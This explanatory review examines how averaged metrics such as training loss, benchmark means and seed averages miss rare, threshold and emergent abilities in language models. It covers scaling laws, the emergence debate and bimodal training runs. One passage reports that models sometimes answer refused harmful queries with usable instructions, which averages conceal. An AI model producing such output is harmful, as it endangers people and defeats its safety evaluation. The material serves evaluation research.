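# How far averaged training and evaluation metrics predict rare or emergent behaviour of AI systems

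## What does an average measure, and what are rare, threshold and emergent behaviours?

An averaged metric summarises many results by their mean. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use averaged metrics at nearly every stage, tracking average error during training and publishing average scores after testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean success rate as the dominant measure even for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or changing a database. A mean is easy to compute and to compare across systems. How well it predicts behaviour that is rare or appears suddenly depends on which results were averaged and on how the behaviour arises.

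### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), it learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the error at that position is −log p, which is zero when the model was certain and right and grows without limit as p shrinks. The training loss is the average of these errors over all N tokens:

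training loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Training lowers this number through many small adjustments to the parameters. Every token has the same weight in the sum, so common words dominate it and a name that occurs twice barely affects it. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) points out that the usual evaluation measures share this equal weighting.

A random number generator sets a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training text, and the seed is the number that determines the generator's output. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, to study later how it changed. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 training runs of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The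 runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints.

As developers add parameters, text and computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve, a regularity called a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. But users care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write code or answer questions. Tasks that test a trained model on something other than predicting its training text are called downstream tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. MMLU, for example, is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and a model's score on it is its average accuracy over roughly 16,000 questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses average scores like this one because, for many benchmarks, outsiders can't get the results on individual questions.

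### Questions, attempts, runs and agents

Most published scores are averages over test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite population of questions. The score is then an estimate of the mean over that population, with a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. This is sound, but the mean doesn't show where the failures are. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32.09% of attempts overall, but 68.62% on the retail tasks and 8.30% on the car insurance tasks. The overall figure would therefore lead a retailer to underestimate the model and an insurer to overestimate it.

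Not every benchmark is this uneven. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly five families of models performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks, and found large differences between benchmarks. Removing overrepresented subdomains changed the average score substantially where performance was uneven but left it comparatively stable where performance was even, so the average was a fair summary of performance on the more even benchmarks.

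An average over questions also discards the reason for each success. *The Cake that is Intelligence* describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the picture. Its accuracy on tagged pictures could not show whether it had learned what a horse looks like.

Averages can also cover repeated attempts at the same task. A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would succeed all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665^20). If each task either always worked or never did, the figure would be 66.5%. The observed 47.53% is much closer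 to the second figure, so this model's success depends largely on the task. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, averaged 51.70%. It solved 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so its results depend far more on chance, a difference that the two averages alone don't show.

Rabanser and colleagues turn the same idea into a measure of consistency. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate, and average the result over tasks. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest gets a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task half the time gets 0, though both have an accuracy of 50%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs, but only 12 of them every time. Yet for every model in that paper, the pooled mean rose by 0.03 or less from the scores already on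 record, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others.

Averaging over training runs means training the same model from several random seeds and taking the mean result. The mean doesn't show the spread between runs, including whether they form one cluster or two. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers. At many model sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs learning a method that worked on numbers longer than those in training, others failing to, and few landing in between. Almost no run would then score near a mean of 50%. The problem is worse for large models, because a developer who can afford only one run has a single draw from the possible results instead of an average.

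How much the random seed matters depends on what is measured. *PolyPythias* found that training was generally highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models that differed only in seed, and found that the models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. Models can therefore agree well on typical text while still disagreeing on unusual text.

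The last case concerns agents acting together. Averaging the results of a thousand agents tested separately does not measure how they affect one another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used a "naming game", in which language-model agents meet in pairs, try to choose the same name, and remember earlier rounds. The same researchers stress in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that populations settled on some names more often than others even when the individual agents started without a preference, so an average over isolated agents would have shown no bias.

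### Rare, threshold and emergent behaviour

A behaviour is rare when a test of ordinary size will probably not show it. Test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Something that happens once in a million answers will almost certainly be absent from a test of 1,000 but will occur about a thousand times in a billion. Rare behaviour is hard to forecast because there are too few observations of it, although the model can already produce it without changing in any way.

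Jones and colleagues study such behaviour using the elicitation probability, the probability that a given query produces a specified behaviour when the model answers it once. They found many queries for which this probability was small but above zero, including some that the model refused on most attempts but occasionally answered with usable instructions. The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities form the tail of the distribution, and much of the risk tends to come from them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a good combined score.

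Threshold behaviour appears only once some quantity, such as model size or the number of participating agents, passes a critical value. In the naming game, for example, a committed minority (agents that stick to one name whatever the others do) can overturn an established convention once it is large enough. The study of social conventions cites theoretical models that put this critical mass between 10% and 40% of the population, and observations of human societies that give a wider range.

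Suppose the critical mass is 25%, and consider ten populations whose committed minorities average 15%. If every minority is 15%, none overturns its population's convention. If nine are 10% and one is 60%, the average is still 15%, but one convention is overturned. More data on the average would not distinguish these cases. Because the response is nonlinear, a forecaster needs to know how the minorities differ in size and where the threshold lies.

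Emergent behaviour is absent at a smaller scale, or earlier in training, and then appears abruptly. Wei and colleagues popularised the term, defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above it. Krakauer and colleagues give the well-known example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would reach only a little over 30% at 175 billion.

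Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way answers are scored. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes several possible explanations for the same curve. The scoring rule may have a cut-off that makes steady progress look like a jump. The ability may follow a transition that is truly sharp only in the limit of very large models and looks smoother in any finite one. Or the network may have formed a new internal mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for something close to this last possibility. They argue that emergence in complexity science requires a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description of the system, whether or not the change is abrupt.

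When a new mechanism forms, what the model has learned changes. Putting a thousand extra test questions to the earlier model would only measure a model that did not yet have the mechanism. With threshold behaviour, by contrast, the rule linking cause to response can stay the same throughout, and forecasters may be able to establish it in advance. The categories overlap, since an ability that emerges in training may also be rare at first, appearing in only one answer out of ten thousand.

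### A test of 1,000 questions

A small example shows how much can disappear in the plainest of these averages, the one over questions. Let a test contain 990 ordinary questions and 10 of a rare kind, say requests that involve an unusual drug interaction. Model A answers every ordinary question correctly and fails all 10 rare ones. Its score is

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%.

Model B also scores 99%, but its 10 errors fall at random, so it has a 99% chance of success on either kind of question. The standard error doesn't distinguish the two models either. It is about 0.3 percentage points for both, and it measures only how precisely the test estimates the mean. The formula has two unknowns, the accuracy on ordinary questions and the accuracy on rare ones, so the single score in the test report cannot determine both.

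Medical researchers call model A's pattern hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an imaging system that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. Scoring each type of case separately exposes the problem, but only if someone thought of the type beforehand and the test includes enough examples of it.

Comparing two versions of a model by their averages has the same weakness. If an update to model A repairs five of the rare failures and breaks five ordinary answers, the score stays at 99%. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examined a dataset in which researchers had added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Over 32 comparisons, the median net change in score was 0.0068, less than one percentage point, but the average change per question, ignoring direction, had a median of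 0.0678. This shows that gains and losses on individual questions can cancel in real results, though the comparisons share questions and related models, so they are far from 32 independent confirmations.

The mean error rate is enough to predict the expected number of errors when users' queries have the same mix as the test. Over a million such queries, models A and B will each make about 10,000 errors, whether or not the errors cluster, so a company that pays a fixed sum to correct each error can budget from the mean alone. The mean is inadequate under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in the test. If the rare kind of query grows from one in a hundred to one in five, model A's error rate rises to 20% while model B's stays at 1%. The mean is also inadequate for a patient who keeps asking about that one drug interaction, or for a company that could not survive a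 single error of a certain kind.

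## Does a smooth fall in training loss predict which abilities a model will have?

Training loss averages over more results than almost any other metric developers use, and it is the easiest to forecast. Developers can often use a few small models to predict the loss of a much larger one before training it. Predicting the larger model's abilities is harder, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of the difficulty comes from the models and how much from the tests.

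### Predicting the loss

The most widely used scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, gives the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to small training runs. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) traces the three terms to a classical way of dividing up error. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because the preceding words never fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having finite text. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term, so the curve falls smoothly and flattens towards a floor.

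Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. If a developer always splits C between parameters and text in the best proportion, the law simplifies to L(C) = E + A/C^α, with new values of A and α.

Fitting the law well takes care. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training text, but Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Subsequent researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count and how to tune small models.

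Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much such details matter and found that tuning, the search for good hyperparameters, matters most. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and then predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they took the best of only 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings at each size, they found no usable law. A law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Small models need a wider search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries too few settings, the small models' losses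 are too high by varying amounts, which distorts the fitted curve.

Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far beyond its data. When the same team fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the sizes they had trained but spread apart at larger ones, because the estimates of E varied widely. This affected their comparison of two network designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. One, called pre-norm, did better at the sizes they tried. In the fitted curves, the other design appeared to overtake it at some larger size when each design had its own E, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one.

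Even a perfect forecast of the training loss would not show what the model had learned. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model suddenly acquires it, cutting the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The training loss falls by only 0.0004, too little to notice on a curve that is already falling. If a model acquires thousands of such skills at different times, the training loss can fall smoothly even though the loss on the tokens each skill affects drops suddenly.

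### From loss to a task score

To forecast a benchmark score, researchers usually add a second step that converts loss into accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use an S-shaped curve:

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the maximum rise above that score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets the steepness (k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). Other teams use an exponential curve. The loss in this step may be the loss on general text or on the correct answers to the task's questions.

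Any error in the first step carries into the second, and its effect depends on where the model is on the curve. Take a four-option multiple-choice test with b = 0.25, a = 0.75 and k = −10. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 9 percentage points. If the loss is still 0.5 above the midpoint, the same error shifts it by about 0.3 points. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to error where the ability is appearing. If a developer's small models are all on the flat part of the curve, many different values of L₀ and k, the constants that determine when accuracy will rise, fit the results equally well.

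Some researchers avoid the S-curve by predicting a second loss instead of a score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues relate the loss on training text to the loss on a task by a shifted power law:

L_task ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted. For each multiple-choice question, the loss is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer. The team trained 528 models on six collections of text. They then tested similar power laws between losses on models with 3.3 billion parameters, which used about 20 times the compute of any model in the fit. The power laws predicted these models' losses well.

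For many tasks κ was below 1, which means that equal reductions in training loss brought larger and larger reductions in task loss, though task loss still changed smoothly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such tasks may resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model fits only when it is large or late in training. By contrast, when they trained models on ordinary web text and measured the loss on program code, further reductions in training loss past a certain point reduced the loss on code only slightly.

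### The dispute over emergence

The sudden jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 are a serious problem for forecasting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes such a jump as a structural break, meaning that the function that fits the early part of the curve doesn't fit the rest, so fitting the early part more carefully won't help predict what follows.

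*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues, in Magnusson and colleagues' summary, that all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy can jump with scale where continuous metrics improve more predictably. Exact match, for example, gives credit only if every token in an answer is right. Suppose the correct answer has 10 tokens, a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and errors are independent. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

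| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact match on 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions, so its developer would report that it lacked the ability. Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter while exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.90. Nothing abrupt happens inside the model in this example. Exact match is p^10, which rises smoothly with p, so a forecaster who knew how p would grow could have predicted the whole exact-match curve.

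The assumption that token errors are independent matters a great deal, though. With ten-token answers, an average accuracy of 0.90 per token is compatible with any exact-match score from 0 to 0.90. The score is 0.90 if one answer in ten is wrong in every token and the rest are perfect, but 0 if every answer has exactly one wrong token. A forecaster can therefore calculate exact match from per-token accuracy only if they also know how errors cluster within answers.

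In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues plotted task scores against loss instead of model size. According to Lourie and colleagues, they were among several teams to find that models with the same loss tend to perform similarly on tasks, even if one is larger and another was trained on more text. Du and colleagues also found that accuracy on some tasks doesn't rise above chance until the loss falls to a certain level.

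Later researchers interpret this threshold in different ways. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the flat stretch to accuracy being a harsh metric, which would mean that Du and Schaeffer agree. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Du's work as evidence that a well-chosen metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Zhao and colleagues, who varied both model size and random seed, also found breakthroughs that persisted under other metrics.

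The two readings have much the same consequence for a forecaster. A known threshold is very useful, because developers can predict a planned model's loss and therefore whether it will cross the threshold. But researchers locate a threshold by observing models that have crossed it. For an ability that no model yet has, a developer can predict the loss but doesn't know what loss the ability requires. Schaeffer's argument suggests a partial solution, because a continuous metric may already be changing while accuracy is still flat. Much of the recent work tries to use this.

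### How often forecasts of task scores succeed

The figure researchers quote most often comes from Lourie and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed the results of Gadre and colleagues (2024). Gadre and colleagues had trained models of various sizes on several text collections and scored them on 46 tasks. On 18 tasks (39%), the score was close to a linear function of the loss after a simple transformation. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, some changed direction, and others were very noisy or had no trend. The rest followed an S-curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling.

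The 39% describes how well a line fits existing models, not how often predictions about larger models succeed, although Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite it as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate. It is also somewhat strict, because it counts S-curves as irregular even though the two-step method can represent an S-curve once some models are past the bend. Still, a developer who assumed a simple trend would have been wrong on most of the tasks, and the tasks included standard benchmarks.

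A more favourable result comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the intermediate loss and predict accuracy from compute directly:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. For example, if α is 0.2 and Q is 0.20 at some compute budget, the formula predicts a Q of 0.36 with ten times the compute and 0.53 with a hundred times. The curve bends upwards at first and flattens later, so it can fit a slow start without a separate threshold.

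The study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. The researchers fitted the formula to runs below a certain compute budget and used it to predict results for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. The direct formula's error differs between the two comparisons, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the first step compounding in the second. On one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models more closely than a rival direct formula but predicted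 the larger ones less accurately.

However, the team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also report that extrapolation became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differed from task to task. They therefore succeeded in predicting how an ability grows once it is visible, but it remains unclear whether anyone could have predicted its first appearance from models that showed no sign of it.

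Patel and colleagues look for an earlier signal. They give a model a worked solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record, at each token, how well the model's predictions match what the expert wrote. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the expert's tokens with some success, so these metrics can change while its accuracy remains at chance.

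The team also tested forecasting on checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The mean error was 2.4 percentage points with the proxies, 5.9 with loss on general text and 5.5 with compute. However, the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. All of these results come from a single model's training run, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do across model sizes. The benchmarks also exclude the hardest reasoning tasks.

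Developers choosing between two collections of training text often need to know only which will produce the better large model, not its exact score. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict this choice. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds, and scored them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of the 150-million-parameter models identified the better collection at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tested gave better decisions for the same compute.

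The 80% is an average over pairs for the combined benchmark score, and results on single benchmarks varied widely. The researchers could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did no better than a trivial guess until they used partly trained copies of the large models. Some pairs are nearly tied, and at 1 billion parameters, changing only the random seed can move some scores by 2 points.

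### What a continuous metric leaves out

Magnusson and colleagues also tried scoring the small models by the average probability they gave the correct answer, instead of by accuracy. On several benchmarks, including two programming tests on which the small models' accuracy was useless, this raised the share of correct decisions to at least about 80% at 0.01% of the full compute. A continuous metric clearly helps in choosing training data. Patel and colleagues later passed 85% on the same collections with about a tenth of that compute, but they picked the best of 80 metrics, so the result probably overstates how good that metric is.

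A smooth, predictable loss curve may measure something users don't care about. On a multiple-choice test, a model is right when it gives the correct option the highest probability, so the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of the leading wrong option from 0.15 to 0.25. The loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still chooses the wrong option.

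Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the loss of Mamba, a type of language model, on the ARC Challenge questions followed a power law as closely as its loss on other tests did, but its accuracy on those questions never rose above chance. Someone who saw only the loss curve would have reported steady, predictable progress on the test.

Researchers can convert the continuous metric into a success rate only if they know how the two are related, and they can measure that relation only on models that sometimes succeed. On the mathematics benchmarks in *DataDecide*, for example, neither accuracy nor probability in the small models predicted which training text would give the best accuracy at 1 billion parameters. More than 80% of predictions were correct when *DataDecide* also measured the large models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer.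 The paper leaves open whether that change of target is justified, and a user who wants to know how many problems the model will solve still needs a prediction of accuracy.

Longer tasks also widen the gap between per-token loss and task success. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent, it gets a 10-token answer entirely right 90% of the time and a 100-token answer 37% of the time. The loss per token is the same in both cases, but a clerk who needs a ten-digit account number would find the model ready and a programmer who needs a working function would not. A spelling slip in a long essay hardly matters, so the continuous metric may be closer to what the reader values there.

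### When loss is a good guide to ability

Loss predicts ability best when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to see how changing one part of the training setup at a time affected the curve linking general loss to task loss. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from Llama to the quite different Mamba, hardly shifted it. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss will therefore probably perform similarly on tasks.

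The guarantee does not hold across models trained on different texts, because two models can reach the same average loss by being good at different things. The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues tested models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a benchmark of conversational questions. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on program code. Among 18 models from six families, Patel and colleagues found that loss on general web text correlated only weakly with scores on hard reasoning tests, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement). The best combinations of their proxy measures reached 0.81 on tests not used in the fitting.

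The test also has to stay the same. Gadre's and Magnusson's teams both trained models on C4 and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. As the loss fell, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved steadily in Magnusson's. The two teams used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, another benchmark, Magnusson's results showed no trend, which Lourie and colleagues attributed to the narrow range of losses among the models. A developer who finds no trend among a few models with similar losses therefore can't infer much about how a model with a much lower loss will perform.

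Most of these forecasts also stop at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Krajewski and colleagues warn that this further training can change the model's scores. Their formula might then need new terms, but they haven't tested which ones.

Finally, the forecasts are more accurate for averages than for single cases. Gadre and colleagues claimed that loss predicts accuracy only for an average over many carefully chosen tasks, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out. OpenAI reported a similar pattern within a single set of programming problems in its GPT-4 technical report (2023), which Krajewski and colleagues describe. OpenAI extrapolated from models with a thousandth of the compute to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on these problems.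 Performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale before it got better, or got better before it got worse, even while the average improved smoothly.

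## What does averaging over training runs hide?

Most published scaling curves use one training run at each model size, or the mean of a few. This matters little when runs that differ only in their random seed perform about the same. For some abilities, performance differs between such runs, and the ability can then seem to appear suddenly at a certain size even though the chance of acquiring it was already rising at smaller sizes.

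### Why single runs jump while the mean moves gradually

Zhao and colleagues, who found bimodal results when small models learned to add long numbers, trained their models from scratch on addition and counting. For addition, the training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. For counting, the model received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second, with sequences of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test. The team trained each model size with 200 random seeds for addition and 250 for counting. They enlarged the models by adding either layers, which are the network's successive processing stages, or attention heads within each layer. An attention head controls how strongly each earlier token influences the model's next prediction.

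On the counting task, the scaling curve for one seed stayed low and then jumped, while the curve for another rose almost in a straight line, even though both used the same data and hyperparameters. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on a single-seed curve is a separate random draw. The curve looks smooth as long as the draws come from one cluster and jumps when they switch to the other.

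A simple formula shows how the mean relates to the two clusters. Let π be the probability that a run succeeds, S the average score of successful runs and F the average score of failed ones. Then

mean = π × S + (1 − π) × F

If a fifth of runs succeed with a score of 90% and the rest score 0%, the mean is 18% and the standard deviation is 36 percentage points. A reader could take "18% ± 36" to mean that scores spread widely around 18%, but no run scores near that value. A developer who trains three such models has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing all three fail. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 14 runs, the smallest n that satisfies 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ ≥ 0.95 when π, the probability that a run succeeds, is 0.2. The table varies only π, keeping the score of successful runs (S) at 90% and of failed runs (F) at 0%.

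| Chance that a run succeeds | Mean score | Most common score | Chance that three runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 86% | 59 |
| 20% | 18% | 0% | 51% | 14 |
| 40% | 36% | 0% | 22% | 6 |
| 60% | 54% | 90% | 6% | 4 |
| 80% | 72% | 90% | 0.8% | 2 |

If the rows stand for models of increasing size, the mean rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% in one step. A developer who trains one model at the third size and one at the fourth has a 36% chance of seeing the ability appear in the larger model, and a 16% chance of finding it present in the smaller model and missing from the larger one. The second result would look like a harmful effect of scale, though it would be due only to chance.

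Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern with addition problems. They counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the test sums right. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except at the step from two layers to three.

Splitting the mean this way also explains an odd result from the counting task. As the team widened the models, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered. Accuracy among successful runs (those above 50%) kept rising with width, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. For example, if the share of successful runs falls from 60% to 40% while their average score rises from 70% to 80%, and failures score zero, the mean drops from 42% to 32%. From the mean alone, a reader would conclude that wider models count less well and miss the improvement among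 those that learn to count.

But the mean can also change suddenly. In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. The training questions were compatible with two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary verb. Only the second gives correct English for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The researchers varied the share of the other training sentences that favoured the correct rule. At 10%, the mean score over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80%, so the probability of success can change quickly. Individual runs scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%. A test made up of sentences that fit both rules would not separate these two groups, because a model scores close to 100% on such sentences whichever rule it has learned.

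### Clusters under continuous metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that exact match can make steady progress look like a jump, so it might also have created the clusters. To check this for addition, Zhao and colleagues averaged the highest single-token loss in each answer over the test, a measure with no cut-off. If the runs differed only by degree, their scores would fill the range between good and bad, but they still formed two clusters. The team used the highest loss because errors were rare, and averaging over all the tokens in an answer would have hidden them.

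The scores split into two clusters at a smaller model size than the one at which the most common score jumped. Highly successful addition runs first appeared when the models had three layers (with eight heads each) or two heads per layer (with six layers). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. In the formula, π rises above zero at that size, but a typical run still fails until π reaches about one half. A researcher with one run per size would probably conclude, wrongly, that only models of the larger size can learn the task. Below the minimum capacity, running more seeds doesn't help. One-layer models counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed on longer sequences, whatever their width.

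To see whether language models behave the same way, the team used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0%. With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% while another scored at least 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. A model three times as large did so at 10%.

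The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from a single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. At 5%, clusters appeared in this loss but not in accuracy, which was close to zero for nearly every model. The training loss had one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so the number developers watch most closely during training did not separate the runs that had acquired the ability from those that hadn't.

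The MMLU experiment is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of runs. Models in the low cluster failed to give an answer in the required format, and a model can reach 25% by naming a valid option at random. The runs therefore differed largely in whether the model could answer a multiple-choice question in the right form. They were also not 80 independent trainings, because the lower layers kept what they had learned in Qwen's original training. The spread between complete training runs could be larger or smaller. An appendix mentions 20 seeds per mixture, instead of 80, for some of the results.

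### When an ability arrives, and why

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten seeds at each of the five model sizes in *PolyPythias*, an extension of the Pythia family of open language models. In their main test, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token. They counted the ability as present if the model's most probable next token was the missing one, and looked for the first checkpoint where this happened.

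At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not acquired the ability by the end of training. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds acquired it, but at widely different points in training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging over runs also hides this jump. If ten runs jump at ten different times, their mean rises in ten small steps, which looks like slow learning even though no run learned slowly.

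The researchers also tested a possible cause of the jump. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoints from just before and just after it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced only one head's attention pattern with the same head's pattern from the later checkpoint, and measured how much the probability of the correct token changed. After doing this for every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once, and the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. One of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both.

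This is good evidence that the network lacked only the attention patterns, at least on that prompt. Even within one task, a single model did not gain the ability on every prompt at the same time. For the 410-million-parameter models, the overlap between the sets of important heads on different prompts averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads. This comparison required correct copying on every prompt, so it included only seven of the ten runs, although all ten had passed the single-prompt test.

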